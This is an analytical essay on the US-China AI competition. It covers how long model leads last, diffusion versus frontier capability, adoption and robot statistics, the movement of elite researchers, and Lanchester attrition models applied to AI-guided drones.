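The errors that understate the gap look larger than those that overstate it. Three or four months is a fair estimate for everyday work, and Wang's six to nine months seems more accurate for long and difficult tasks.

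### Do AI leads last?

Abiri argues that developing AI faster doesn't give a country a lasting lead. The argument is aimed at politicians who want to drop safety rules so that their country can get ahead, which makes sense only if the lead lasts. During 2024, the American lead over China shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on the MATH problems. The United States had more computing power and nearly twelve times as much private investment, but its lead still shrank.

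Abiri's main explanation is that abilities quickly become cheaper to reproduce. Training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. DeepSeek reportedly spent about $6 million on training to match an American model that had cost roughly $100 million, though Abiri grants that the full development cost was probably much higher. Knowledge also spreads through published papers, security breaches and employees changing jobs. If Abiri is right, a country that gives up safety for speed would accept permanent risks for a few months' advantage.

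Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Scores on MMLU and MATH converged partly because the best models had few questions left to get wrong, and cheaper training helps the leader as well as its rivals. Abiri is right that any particular ability spreads within months, but a leader can stay ahead if it gains new abilities as rivals match its old ones. American models have kept that kind of lead on Epoch AI's index since 2023.

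A developer could try to extend its lead by making its work harder to copy. It could stop publishing research, keep its strongest model to itself and guard the weights as closely as a state secret, much as Aschenbrenner recommends. Rivals then could not distill the hidden model and would find it harder to steal, but they could still hire the developer's staff or make the same discoveries.

Keeping a model secret, however, means giving up the revenue from selling access to it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their users, and stresses that revenue pays for further investment. Both advantages require customers, and any customer might be collecting answers for a rival. Hiding a model would make sense only if its owner gained more by using it privately, for instance to speed up research.

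Companies can instead sell access and try to block customers who copy answers in bulk. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the reasons Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. If Chinese developers have relied heavily on distillation, the lag should lengthen as access tightens. A lag that stays at three or four months would probably mean they were relying more on their own research than their accusers believe.

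### The same lag at different speeds

A time lead is the number of months by which a follower trails. A capability lead is how much weaker its systems are on a given day. The two can move in opposite directions, because a month brings more improvement when progress is fast. If some measure of ability doubles at a steady rate, then:

leader's advantage = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Mozilla applied this to the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the same work takes a person. It estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind and that the closed frontier was doubling every 5.5 months. The leader could therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. A six-month lead would be worth very different amounts at other speeds:

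| Time for ability to double | Advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 5.5 months | 2.1 times |
| 2 months | 8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

If the doubling time is two years, a follower six months behind has systems that are nearly as good, and a modest advantage in numbers would make up the difference. But the gap would be far larger than any that tank factories had to overcome if the doubling time were one month.

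Progress seems to have sped up. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158 the following April, a gain of about one point a month. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, a gain of more than two points a month since April. A follower six months behind would have trailed by about 6 points at the earlier pace and 14 at the later one. Three models give only a rough trend, but they show how China could stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows.

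By contrast, Mozilla found that the length of tasks that open models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But followers often improve quickly while copying known methods, and may slow down once they have to find new ones.

For some purposes, a rival only needs a model that is good enough to do the task, even if better ones exist. Bogaart and colleagues report that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from repairs that had not yet reached users. Better American models already existed, but they would have protected those users only if someone had used them to deliver the repairs sooner.

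## Does wide use of AI matter more than having the best model?

A better model can't make a browser safer or a factory faster until someone uses it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that great powers rise by spreading new technologies through many industries, and that inventing them first matters much less. If he is right, wide use of AI is a kind of industrial mass, and a lead of six or nine months in the best model is worth little.

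### How a technology makes a country powerful

Ding studies general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, such as electricity or the computer. In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), he argues that most of the gain from such a technology comes later, as it spreads to industries beyond the one that developed it. Each of them has to find engineers, adapt its machines and agree on standards before the technology raises its output much. The country that does this fastest, in the most industries, outgrows its rivals for decades. Ding is arguing against the usual account, which credits a country's rise to a few leading sectors, such as cotton textiles or chemicals, where the pioneer dominates a fast-growing new industry and gets rich from it.

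Ding's main example is the United States between 1870 and 1914. Britain, France and Germany were stronger in science and built very sophisticated machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal. American companies used such tools in far more industries, making goods from standardised, interchangeable parts. Ding attributes this partly to a broad supply of practical engineers with close ties to industry. The same methods later helped American factories build tens of thousands of aircraft, so the sheer quantity of American equipment in the Second World War came partly from the earlier spread of machine tools across industries.

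The United States also had a fast-growing population, a continent-sized market and plenty of raw materials, and their effects are hard to separate from the effect of diffusion. There have also been only a few industrial revolutions to compare. Finally, a country can only spread a technology it has access to, and American companies could buy or copy European machine tools.

Ding expects the AI contest to be slow. He said in 2022 that the effect on national productivity might take four decades to appear, which would mean about 2050 counting from the advances of the 2010s. In the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), he calls the contest a "diffusion marathon". He thinks the American and Chinese governments worry too much about being first, but he told The Wire China, a magazine on the Chinese economy, that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. In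 Senate testimony, Ding (2023) described a Chinese "diffusion deficit", a gap between the country's ability to innovate and its ability to put innovations to wide use. He also limited his claim to economic growth and said that it had less bearing on other ways AI might affect national security.

### Who uses AI more?

Estimates of business AI use in the United States range from 17 to 78 per cent, depending on who is surveyed and how firms are weighted. The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of businesses every two weeks, and its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share using AI at 17 to 20 per cent between December 2025 and May 2026. That figure counts all firms equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Bureau working paper, weights firms by number of employees and gets 32 per cent. In surveys of individuals,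 about 41 per cent say they use generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) for work, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, which summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, gives 78 per cent for American firms.

None of these figures distinguishes a company where one clerk drafts emails with a chatbot from one that has rebuilt its warehouse around AI. Trends are also unreliable because, as the Federal Reserve points out, the survey question changed. The Bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and since November 2025 has asked about "any of its business functions", so part of any rise across that date comes from the new wording.

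China has more AI users than the United States has office workers, but estimates of how many differ by hundreds of millions. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports an official count for the end of June, equal to just over half the population. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimate for the first half of 2025, which was 15.4 per cent of working-age adults, or roughly 150 million people, against 26.3 per cent in the United States. The two counts are about a year apart, but growth in that year probably explains only part of the gap, because Microsoft's American figure rose by less than seven percentage points over the same period.

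The methods explain more of it. Microsoft starts from activity on over a billion Windows devices and then adjusts for devices it has no data on, which is a poor way to measure use among people who are mostly on phones. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in parts of China and that the measure leaves out AI built into other software. The official Chinese count, by contrast, presumably overstates use, since a person who asks a chatbot one question may count as much as a programmer who uses it all day. The Wire China still judged in February 2026 that Chinese adoption was significantly below American. That is probably right for office work, but nobody seems to have good enough data to judge other uses.

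Robots are easier to count. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 per cent of the world total, while American factories installed almost 38,500, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). China has about 2 million at work, according to the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), while American factories had 393,700 in 2024, according to Control Design's *US lags behind China in factory robot deployment* (2025).

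China also has about eight times as many factory workers as the United States, so it has fewer robots per worker despite having far more in total. The total matters for wartime production, but the number per worker matters more for Ding's theory. Robot counts are an imperfect measure of AI use, because many industrial robots just repeat a programmed movement.

Only a few measures cover both countries in the same way:

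| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working-age adults using AI tools, first half of 2025 | 26.3% | 15.4% | THE Journal |
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | 38,500 | 354,000 | International Federation of Robotics |
| Robots at work per 10,000 factory workers | about 300 | about 190 | Calculated from the totals above, with 13 million and 105 million workers |
| Robots installed in 2025 per 10,000 factory workers | about 30 | about 34 | Calculated in the same way |

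Effects on output are harder to find in either country. The executives in the NBER survey reported only small effects on productivity and employment so far. In China, the consultancy Accenture found 46 per cent of firms using generative AI across their functions, but fewer than one in ten firms have turned AI adoption into productivity (Yicai Global, *Fewer Than One in 10 Chinese Firms Translate AI Adoption Into Productivity*). McKinsey's head in China similarly told Caixin Global (2026) that Chinese companies are the most active in adopting AI but struggle to make money from it. Such surveys can miss real benefits, for example when staff do the same work in less time and nobody records the difference. Both Ding's theory and the view that AI is overrated predict small effects at this stage.

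### The wrong race?

Klaassen and McDonald (2026) take Ding's argument further in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, an essay for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. They think that whoever builds AI into factories, transport and public services will win. Models near the frontier are good enough for most of that work, they say, and China may be years ahead at it. They point to 18 fully automated port terminals with 27 more under construction, power grids that recover from faults in seconds, and DeepSeek's models in 260 hospitals.

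Klaassen and McDonald also stress trust, because they expect distrustful workers and customers to resist AI. In a 2025 survey by the public-relations firm Edelman, 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States. Klaassen and McDonald want independent safety testing, protection for workers and a public say in the rules, which they think would speed up adoption. They do not want Western governments to copy Beijing, whose methods depend on weak protection for privacy and civil liberties.

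Some of the evidence in Klaassen and McDonald's essay is weaker than its advice. They write that China has passed Germany and Japan in robot density, but the robotics federation's newer figures, reported by the German trade magazine Computer & Automation, are 449 robots per 10,000 workers in Germany, 446 in Japan and 166 in China. (The federation had ranked China ahead of both in 2024, apparently because it counted far fewer Chinese factory workers.) The essay also mentions an "Agent Hospital" whose virtual doctors treat thousands of patients a day, but in the original 2024 project the patients were virtual too. It also cites a finding that 95 per cent of American AI deployments had no measurable effect on profit, but Accenture's result for China suggests that this problem is not limited to the West.

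Trust is also a weak guide to use. Klaassen and McDonald themselves say that trust in AI is lowest in rich countries, yet those countries use it more on average. IT之家's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of Microsoft's figures for the second quarter of 2026, puts use at nearly 50 per cent of working-age people in Ireland, France and Norway. The average was 28.8 per cent for the richer countries of the "global North" and 16.2 per cent for the South. Some people in China may also hesitate to tell a pollster that they distrust a technology the state promotes.

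On this evidence, China leads in automating heavy industry and ports, but it isn't clear that it leads in using AI more generally. Klaassen and McDonald rely on Ding for the value of deployment but reach nearly the opposite conclusion about which country is better at it. Their view of China's intentions is better supported. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI. He thinks they want AI mainly as a tool they can apply (Chan 2026).

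### Work that only the best models can do

The benefit a country gets from AI depends on how widely people use it and on how much it helps each time:

national gain = share of work that uses AI × gain on that work

If one country uses a modest model in 40 per cent of its work and raises output in that work by 5 per cent, its total output rises by 2 per cent. If another country uses a better model in only 15 per cent of its work but raises output there by 20 per cent, its total output rises by 3 per cent. Wider use therefore makes up for a worse model only when the difference in quality is small.

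For some work, a weaker model can't do the job at all. Kimi K3 built no working attacks on Chrome in the government test, and deploying it more widely would not have changed that. Long projects are similar, because errors compound over many steps.

Klaassen and McDonald make an exception for some military uses, where slightly faster inference could be decisive, but having the best model also matters more in advanced hacking, long software projects and scientific research. Their own examples (ports, power grids, hospital admissions) are mostly jobs that a model some months old can do. Followers also tend to catch up within a year on work that only the best models can do, so the leader gains most where a few months' head start is enough to do something that a rival cannot undo.

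How much those months matter depends on how fast AI spreads. A lead of seven months is about 1.5 per cent of Ding's four decades, but it would be about 12 per cent if AI spread in five years. Microsoft has called AI the fastest-adopted technology in history. It spreads quickly because it reaches people over the internet, on phones and computers they already own. Factories, by contrast, gained little from electricity until they replaced a central engine and its belts with a separate motor for each machine, which often meant rebuilding.

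But signing up for AI is easier than reorganising work around it. A McKinsey survey from November 2025, as summarised by Caixin Global, found that about 90 per cent of companies worldwide were experimenting with AI, but fewer than 10 per cent had deployed it across the whole organisation. The number of users has grown as quickly as it did for the internet, but companies seem to be reorganising work at a pace closer to that of electricity. AI agents may speed up the reorganisation, since they can write the software that connects a company's old systems, which used to be slow and expensive. But they can't rewrite a hospital's liability rules or persuade a manager to give up a department. Forty years seems too long for this reorganisation, but the growth in users is no reason to expect it to take only five.

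### When breadth is mass and when it is consumption

Wide use strengthens a country when it produces money, data or skills that the country would otherwise lack. Paying customers help fund the next chips, but those who don't pay still use up compute, and China has little to spare. Alibaba and Tencent ran huge marketing campaigns at the 2026 Chinese new year to attract users, so for now some of China's 700 million AI users are an expense. Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) reports that 76 per cent of them use AI to get answers, 48 per cent to process images or video and 38 per cent to process text. These uses include both work and entertainment, which the survey does not separate.

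Factory data are a stronger case. *Two Loops*, a paper by the same congressional commission that proposed the AI Manhattan Project, argues that Chinese manufacturers who use AI accumulate industrial data that nobody else has, and that export controls on chips do little to prevent this. A record of which welds failed, and at what temperature, can improve the next welding system. A million requests for dinner recipes are worth much less, because developers already have plenty of text about cooking.

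People also learn by trying. Fortune describes Sun Lei, a human resources manager in China who went to an event about a new AI tool because she was afraid of falling behind and hoped it would help her find and screen job applicants. If it does and her colleagues copy her, the company keeps what she learned. Usage statistics would count her as an AI user even if she gave up after a week and nothing else came of it.

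Wide use abroad can also bring a developer little benefit. All of the top six models in one global usage ranking were Chinese, according to Yicai Global. But a foreign company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers pays the developer nothing and sends back no data. The developer may gain influence, and perhaps free fixes from outside programmers. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, judged the contest entirely by how widely a country's technology is used, and said that America would be winning if 80 per cent of the world used its technology. He was including chips and cloud services, which do bring in money, as well as models.

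Even frivolous use of AI can build up a reserve of computing power. In 1942 American car factories stopped making civilian cars and turned to tanks and aircraft engines, so car buyers had unintentionally helped pay for weapons factories. A data centre that makes comic videos could switch to military planning or AI research in an afternoon. This helps the United States more than China, because American consumers are paying for far more chips.

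Armed forces face the same difficulty as companies. In 1940 France had about as many tanks as Germany, some of them better armoured, but it scattered many among its infantry and lost. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, complain that American security agencies get the newest models late, buy slowly and resist changing how they work. They think China has a structural advantage because the state obliges companies to share technology with the military. That may put software into more Chinese headquarters. It is much harder to judge from outside whether officers there would trust its advice or be allowed to act on it, and China has not fought a major war since 1979.

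## Do a few outstanding researchers count for more than many trained engineers?

The German and Japanese air forces generally kept their best pilots in combat until they died or the war ended. The United States usually sent experienced pilots home after a tour of duty, and many of them taught recruits. Germany's top ace, Erich Hartmann, claimed 352 victories, while the top American ace, Richard Bong, claimed 40. But by 1944 the average American fighter pilot had far more training than the average German one.

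The closest equivalent in AI to an ace pilot is a researcher who finds a method that changes how everybody builds models. Such researchers are scarce, and companies bid for them. The schools, universities and employers that train hundreds of thousands of engineers correspond to the wartime pilot training programmes.

### The case for the aces

Some of the most important advances have come from very small teams. In 2015 Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing found a way to train much deeper neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind modern AI. Until then, networks had become harder to train beyond a certain number of layers. In their design, ResNet, a block of layers computes only a correction F(x) to its input x and passes on x + F(x), so it can leave the input unchanged by making the correction zero. Nearly all generative models now use this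 idea. *Nature* found that the ResNet paper was the most cited research of this century, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article.

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, thinks top talent is still this concentrated. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he suggests that the number of top researchers driving the biggest innovations may be only in the "double digits". This is an informed guess, not based on a count, but employers have acted as if they agreed. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered $100 million signing bonuses to lure key researchers from rivals.

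A bonus of that size can make sense even if the recruit is only slightly better than the next candidate. If a company spends $10 billion a year on compute and one person's ideas make that compute 1 per cent more productive, the company gains $100 million a year. The same ideas would be worth a tenth as much to a company with a tenth of the compute, so the bonuses partly reflect how many chips American companies own. They also reflect a researcher's value to one company, which can be very different from the value to a country. For example, the United States has the same researchers after Meta hires someone from OpenAI.

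An outstanding researcher puts a country ahead until somebody else would have made the same discovery. Chinese developers are only months behind those in California. Published papers and distillation explain some of that, so the lag doesn't show how quickly Chinese researchers would have found everything by themselves. But such a short lag still makes it hard to believe the strongest version of the elite theory, that a few dozen people in California are irreplaceable.

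### The case for the pipeline

A good idea needs people to make it work. Engineers keep thousands of chips running together, clean the training data and find out why a run has failed. Others adapt the finished model for use in a bank or a shipyard. DeepSeek's seven main papers have 356 authors between them. A core of 31 people appear on all seven, and the other 325, more than nine in ten, appear on only some.

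Ding's argument for wide use is also an argument for training many engineers over relying on star scientists. He told Stanford HAI that nineteenth-century Britain trained too few mechanical engineers. Germany trained plenty, but taught them theory and left them poorly connected to industry, so counting degrees can mislead. In the United States, the Morrill Act created land-grant universities to teach practical subjects, and within a few decades the number of universities rose from fewer than 20 to more than 100.

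China is far ahead by that count. In 2020 it awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, while the United States awarded 500,000. The research firm Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, using the same data, reports that China has more of these researchers than the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe combined.

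A larger pool should also contain more exceptional people. If one graduate in 10,000 can do outstanding research, China's class of 2020 contains 170 of them and the American class 50. But the best person in the larger class is probably only a little better than the best in the smaller one. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 1.7 million people is typically about 4.9 standard deviations above average, and the best of 500,000 about 4.7. Research achievement is probably more unequal than a bell curve implies, which would widen the difference at the top. The comparison also holds only if each country employs just its own graduates, but the United States also hires graduates from other countries.

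### Where leading researchers train and work

The best data on leading researchers come from Damien Ma and Binyi Yang's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026). They define a top researcher as anyone with a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of these people from first degree to current employer. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the people they traced had entered their own career histories on OpenReview, the site that handles submissions.

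An earlier team at the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, did the same for the 2019 and 2022 conferences with much smaller samples. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the 2019 results, which cover 675 people.

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| At work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
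| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese graduates who are in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| Source | Sheehan and Zhuang | Carnegie Endowment | Carnegie Endowment |

In six years, China's share rose from a fifth of the American share to well above it. The sources agree on that direction but differ on the exact figures. For 2022, Sheehan and Zhuang give 42 and 28 per cent for the two countries, while Ma and Yang give 46 and 27. An analysis by The Economist found that half of the 2025 authors had started in China, not 57 per cent.

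NeurIPS accepted roughly twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so the number of its authors working in the United States probably rose by about half, even though their share fell. The number working in China rose much faster.

The definition of "top" matters more. Ma and Yang call these authors the "Navy Seals" of the field, but there are 25,677 of them, and Davidson's few dozen would be a tiny fraction of that group. NeurIPS authorship is therefore better evidence about the supply of strong researchers than about the few outstanding ones. The count also misses people who publish nothing, and the leading American developers don't publish much of their best work. Google was the top employer in the 2022 survey and Peking University was in 2025, but some of that change may be due to American companies publishing less.

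Staff lists give more direct evidence about frontier labs. Half of the first recruits to Meta's Superintelligence Labs came from China, according to a leaked list reported by 凤凰网. The Economist found that 15 per cent of the people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. The Meta list covers a small, extremely well-paid group, whereas a model's credits include many kinds of engineers. Chinese graduates may therefore be most common among the most sought-after people, though two lists are limited evidence.

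American AI therefore relies on researchers educated in China. In 2022, 38 per cent of the top researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Ma and Yang found that this share had risen by four percentage points by 2025. Only 13 per cent of their whole sample took a first degree in the United States.

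Ma and Yang report a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures include everyone who has moved since university, however long ago, not just those who moved in 2025. About 3,500 people in the sample work in the United States and about 1,340 took their first degree there, and the difference is almost exactly the reported US gain.

Their most quoted number is also easy to misread. For every American graduate working in China, the sample contains 30 Chinese graduates working in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes the American graduate as a researcher who moved from the United States to China, which sounds like a Chinese scientist going home. The ratio shows that China attracts very few Americans, but it doesn't count Chinese researchers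 who return.

### Who goes home?

Sheehan and Zhuang's 2019 sample included exactly 100 people with first degrees from China who were then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still in the United States, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who started Moonshot AI in 2023 after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best open-weight model in the world, so losing 10 per cent of the group may have had a disproportionately large effect.

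Studies of DeepSeek's staff seem to suggest the opposite. Johnston and Zegart found in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* that 24 per cent of the company's authors had American ties and that nearly 70 per cent of those now work in China. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers all 356 authors. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China. Most of the thirteen who had spent at least five years in the United States had also returned to China.

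These results are consistent with the 87 in 100 because the two studies sampled different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people who already had positions in America, while Johnston and Zegart started with people who had written papers for DeepSeek. A researcher who went to Google and stayed there would rarely appear in the DeepSeek group, so that group can't be used to measure how well America keeps its Chinese researchers.

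Johnston and Zegart's study of DeepSeek's authors is much better evidence of whether China needs American training. They have career histories for 271 authors, of whom 145 (53.5 per cent) have only ever belonged to Chinese institutions. In the core team of 31, at least ten have never worked or studied elsewhere. The 80 authors with any American experience are the most cited group, with an average of 4,108 citations each. That may be because of what they learned abroad, or because American universities pick students who are already outstanding. Fame also inflates citation counts. The median for all the authors rose from 249 to 681 in a year, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's papers.

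Across the sciences as a whole, the number of Chinese scientists returning to China has risen sharply. A Stanford study of 1.2 million scholars, described in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, counted 31 ethnically Chinese scientists who moved from overseas to China in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. Returns among AI researchers may rise later. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas* tracks 10,969 researchers by the year of their doctorate and finds that decisions to return tend to come seven to ten years afterwards. If so, many of Sheehan and Zhuang's 87 have only just reached the stage at which people tend to leave.

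Government policy now pushes in the same direction. The Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers large research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), and Chinese AI and chip companies are giving engineers shares to keep them. These measures can have had little effect on the 2025 data, because most of the researchers it covers chose their country years earlier.

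Such barriers probably hurt America's supply of trained engineers more than its supply of outstanding researchers. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at the Singapore institute RSIS, expects elite researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. Meta can pay a six-figure visa fee for someone it has offered $100 million, but a small company may not be willing to pay it for a new graduate.

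### Do researchers follow the chips?

An expert on AI talent told MIT Technology Review (2024) that elite researchers generally want to work at the most cutting-edge places. For people who train large models, that means places with plenty of chips, because someone with 100 chips can't test an idea that needs 10,000. America has about seven times China's compute and, on Digital Science's figures, little more than a quarter as many AI researchers, which gives it about 25 times as much compute per researcher. Most of that compute serves customers, and most researchers never use a large cluster, so the difference matters most to the few who train frontier models.

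The same ratio suggests that China's surplus of researchers is a smaller advantage than it looks. Adding ten people to a shared cluster mostly makes everyone wait longer to use it, though some of them will find ways to do more with less computing power.

But access to chips can't be the main reason people live where they do. American controls on the most advanced chips began in October 2022, and the share of Chinese graduates who stay in China has since risen from 57 to 69 per cent. Sheehan and Zhuang offer a simpler explanation. China had few places to do frontier research five or ten years ago and now has many, where Chinese graduates don't have to work in a second language or worry about a visa. Most people may need only enough compute to do interesting work.

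### People cannot be copied

When a researcher moves to a rival country, the rival gains their future work and the country they left loses it. Stealing a model's weights is different because the owner still has the original. In the Second World War, the movement of researchers favoured the Allies. Leo Szilard fled Germany in 1933 and Enrico Fermi left Italy in 1938, and both later worked on the American atomic bomb.

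Researchers' knowledge is easier to share, because those who move take it with them and their old colleagues still have it. Li calls the unwritten part of this knowledge the tacit layer, and thinks this part stops moving when ordinary engineers stay at home.

People also take a long time to train. A student who starts a first degree in 2026 will probably finish a doctorate in about 2035. A country that is short of researchers today can recruit them from abroad or do without.

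Teaching is the closest thing to copying a skilled person, and the American air forces used their veterans as teachers. Of the 87 researchers who stayed in the United States, 40 are professors and 41 work for companies, many of whom left universities to do so. A professor who takes a bonus to join a technology company may speed up next year's model but leave fewer trained researchers in 2035. Companies teach their junior staff, but mostly those who already have a degree. Of the ten researchers who went to China, five now train students there.

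### When AI does more of the research

How much these numbers will matter depends on which part of the job AI takes over first. If it takes over the engineering but remains poor at choosing what to work on, a few people with excellent judgement could each direct thousands of agents, so outstanding researchers would matter even more. China's great advantage in trained engineers would shrink, because whoever had more chips could run more AI engineers.

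If AI systems could also match the best human researchers, neither a few outstanding people nor a large supply of trained engineers would count for much in AI research. Davidson compares the change to replacing one family of researchers with a city the size of New York. Epoch AI estimates that the world's new chips could run agents for as many hours as 140 million full-time employees work. If one in a thousand of those agents could do a researcher's job, there would be 140,000 of them, nearly three times China's 51,000 AI researchers. Most of the chips are in the United States, but the AI systems, unlike human researchers, could be stolen and copied.

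In 2025 Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, told Transformer that models were still very far from doing even fairly simple software tasks by themselves. Agents now routinely finish much longer tasks. If AI keeps improving at close to that rate, software work will have changed several times before this year's students get their doctorates. People who work with physical equipment will probably be needed for longer. A chip factory depends on engineers who know why a particular machine spoils wafers, and they learn most of that by working with the machine. China's 1.7 million science and engineering graduates a year may count for more in chip factories than in developing the next ResNet.

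## When do numerous AI-guided weapons defeat better ones?

A combat drone that flies itself doesn't need an ace pilot like Hartmann or Bong, or a flight school to train new ones. But a factory still has to build it, and an enemy can still shoot it down. Leaving nuclear weapons aside, a war between such drones is therefore the form of AI competition most like the war of 1943. Even so, the larger force wins through numbers only under certain conditions, the most important being that it can use all its weapons against the enemy at once.

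### Two laws of attrition

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple model of how two forces wear each other down. Let A and B be the number of units each side has left. Each of A's units destroys α enemy units per hour, and each of B's destroys β. If every unit can find and aim at an enemy, then:

dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

In words, each side's losses per hour equal the number of enemy units times the lethality of each. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves dA/dB = βB ÷ αA, or αA dA = βB dB. Integrating both sides, which means adding up all the small changes over the battle, gives:

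αA² − βB² = constant

If this quantity is positive at the start, it stays positive, so B must run out of units first. A force's strength is therefore the lethality of each unit times the square of the number of units, which is Lanchester's square law. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives the example of a force twice as large as an enemy whose units are three times as effective. The larger force wins because 2² is more than 3.

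Fighting doesn't always work like that. If it breaks up into one-on-one duels, as *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes combat under "ancient conditions", the extra units on the larger side just wait their turn. Something similar happens when both sides fire blindly into an area, as artillery often does. The more units a side has in the area, the more of them a random shell will hit, so its own numbers now add to its losses:

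dA/dt = −βAB

dB/dt = −αAB

Dividing these gives dA/dB = β ÷ α, so αA − βB = constant. A side's strength is now its lethality times its numbers, rather than the square of its numbers. Under this linear law, MacKay's larger force would lose, because its strength of 2 is less than its opponent's 3.

### 300 aircraft against 950

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) applies the square law to AI-guided aircraft. The paper comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon. In its example, as summarised in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, one side has 300 autonomous fighters and the other has 950 cheaper drones. Each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone.

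Under the square law, the fighters have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones have 950² = 902,500. The drones win, and about 304 of them survive, which is the square root of the difference. Under the linear law, the fighters have a strength of 9 × 300 = 2,700 and the drones have 950. The fighters win, and 1,750 ÷ 9, or about 194, survive.

The fighters can also win under the square law if they don't face all the drones at once. MacKay shows that fighting a force one half at a time halves its total strength. If the drones arrive in two groups of 475, each group has a strength of 225,625.

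| How the battle goes | Fighters' strength | Drones' strength | Winner | Units left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed fire, everyone fights at once | 810,000 | 902,500 | Drones | 304 |
| Aimed fire, drones arrive in two groups | 810,000 | 451,250 | Fighters | 200 |
| Duels or unaimed fire | 2,700 | 950 | Fighters | 194 |

ScienceBlog reports that the fighters kill nine drones for every loss and that the drones win every time. These claims are inconsistent. If the 300 fighters destroyed nine drones for each loss, they could destroy 2,700, and the 950 drones would run out first. In the square-law battle, each fighter kills nine times as fast as each drone but has three drones shooting at it. Over the whole battle, the fighters destroy only about two drones for each fighter lost.

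The figure of nine comes from two days of combat in 1945, from which Burdette and colleagues estimate that Germany's Me 262 jet was about nine times as lethal as the P-51D Mustang. Three Mustangs for every jet would have been enough to offset that, since the square root of 9 is 3. They suggest that nine is probably about the largest edge any side can get over a sophisticated rival. Two days of fighting is weak evidence for such a limit, because a few lucky encounters could change the ratio a good deal. American pilots also learned to catch the jets during takeoff and landing, when their speed was no help. Nine seems reasonable as a rough guide to how large the quality gap between piloted aircraft can get, but it is much less certain as a limit on software.

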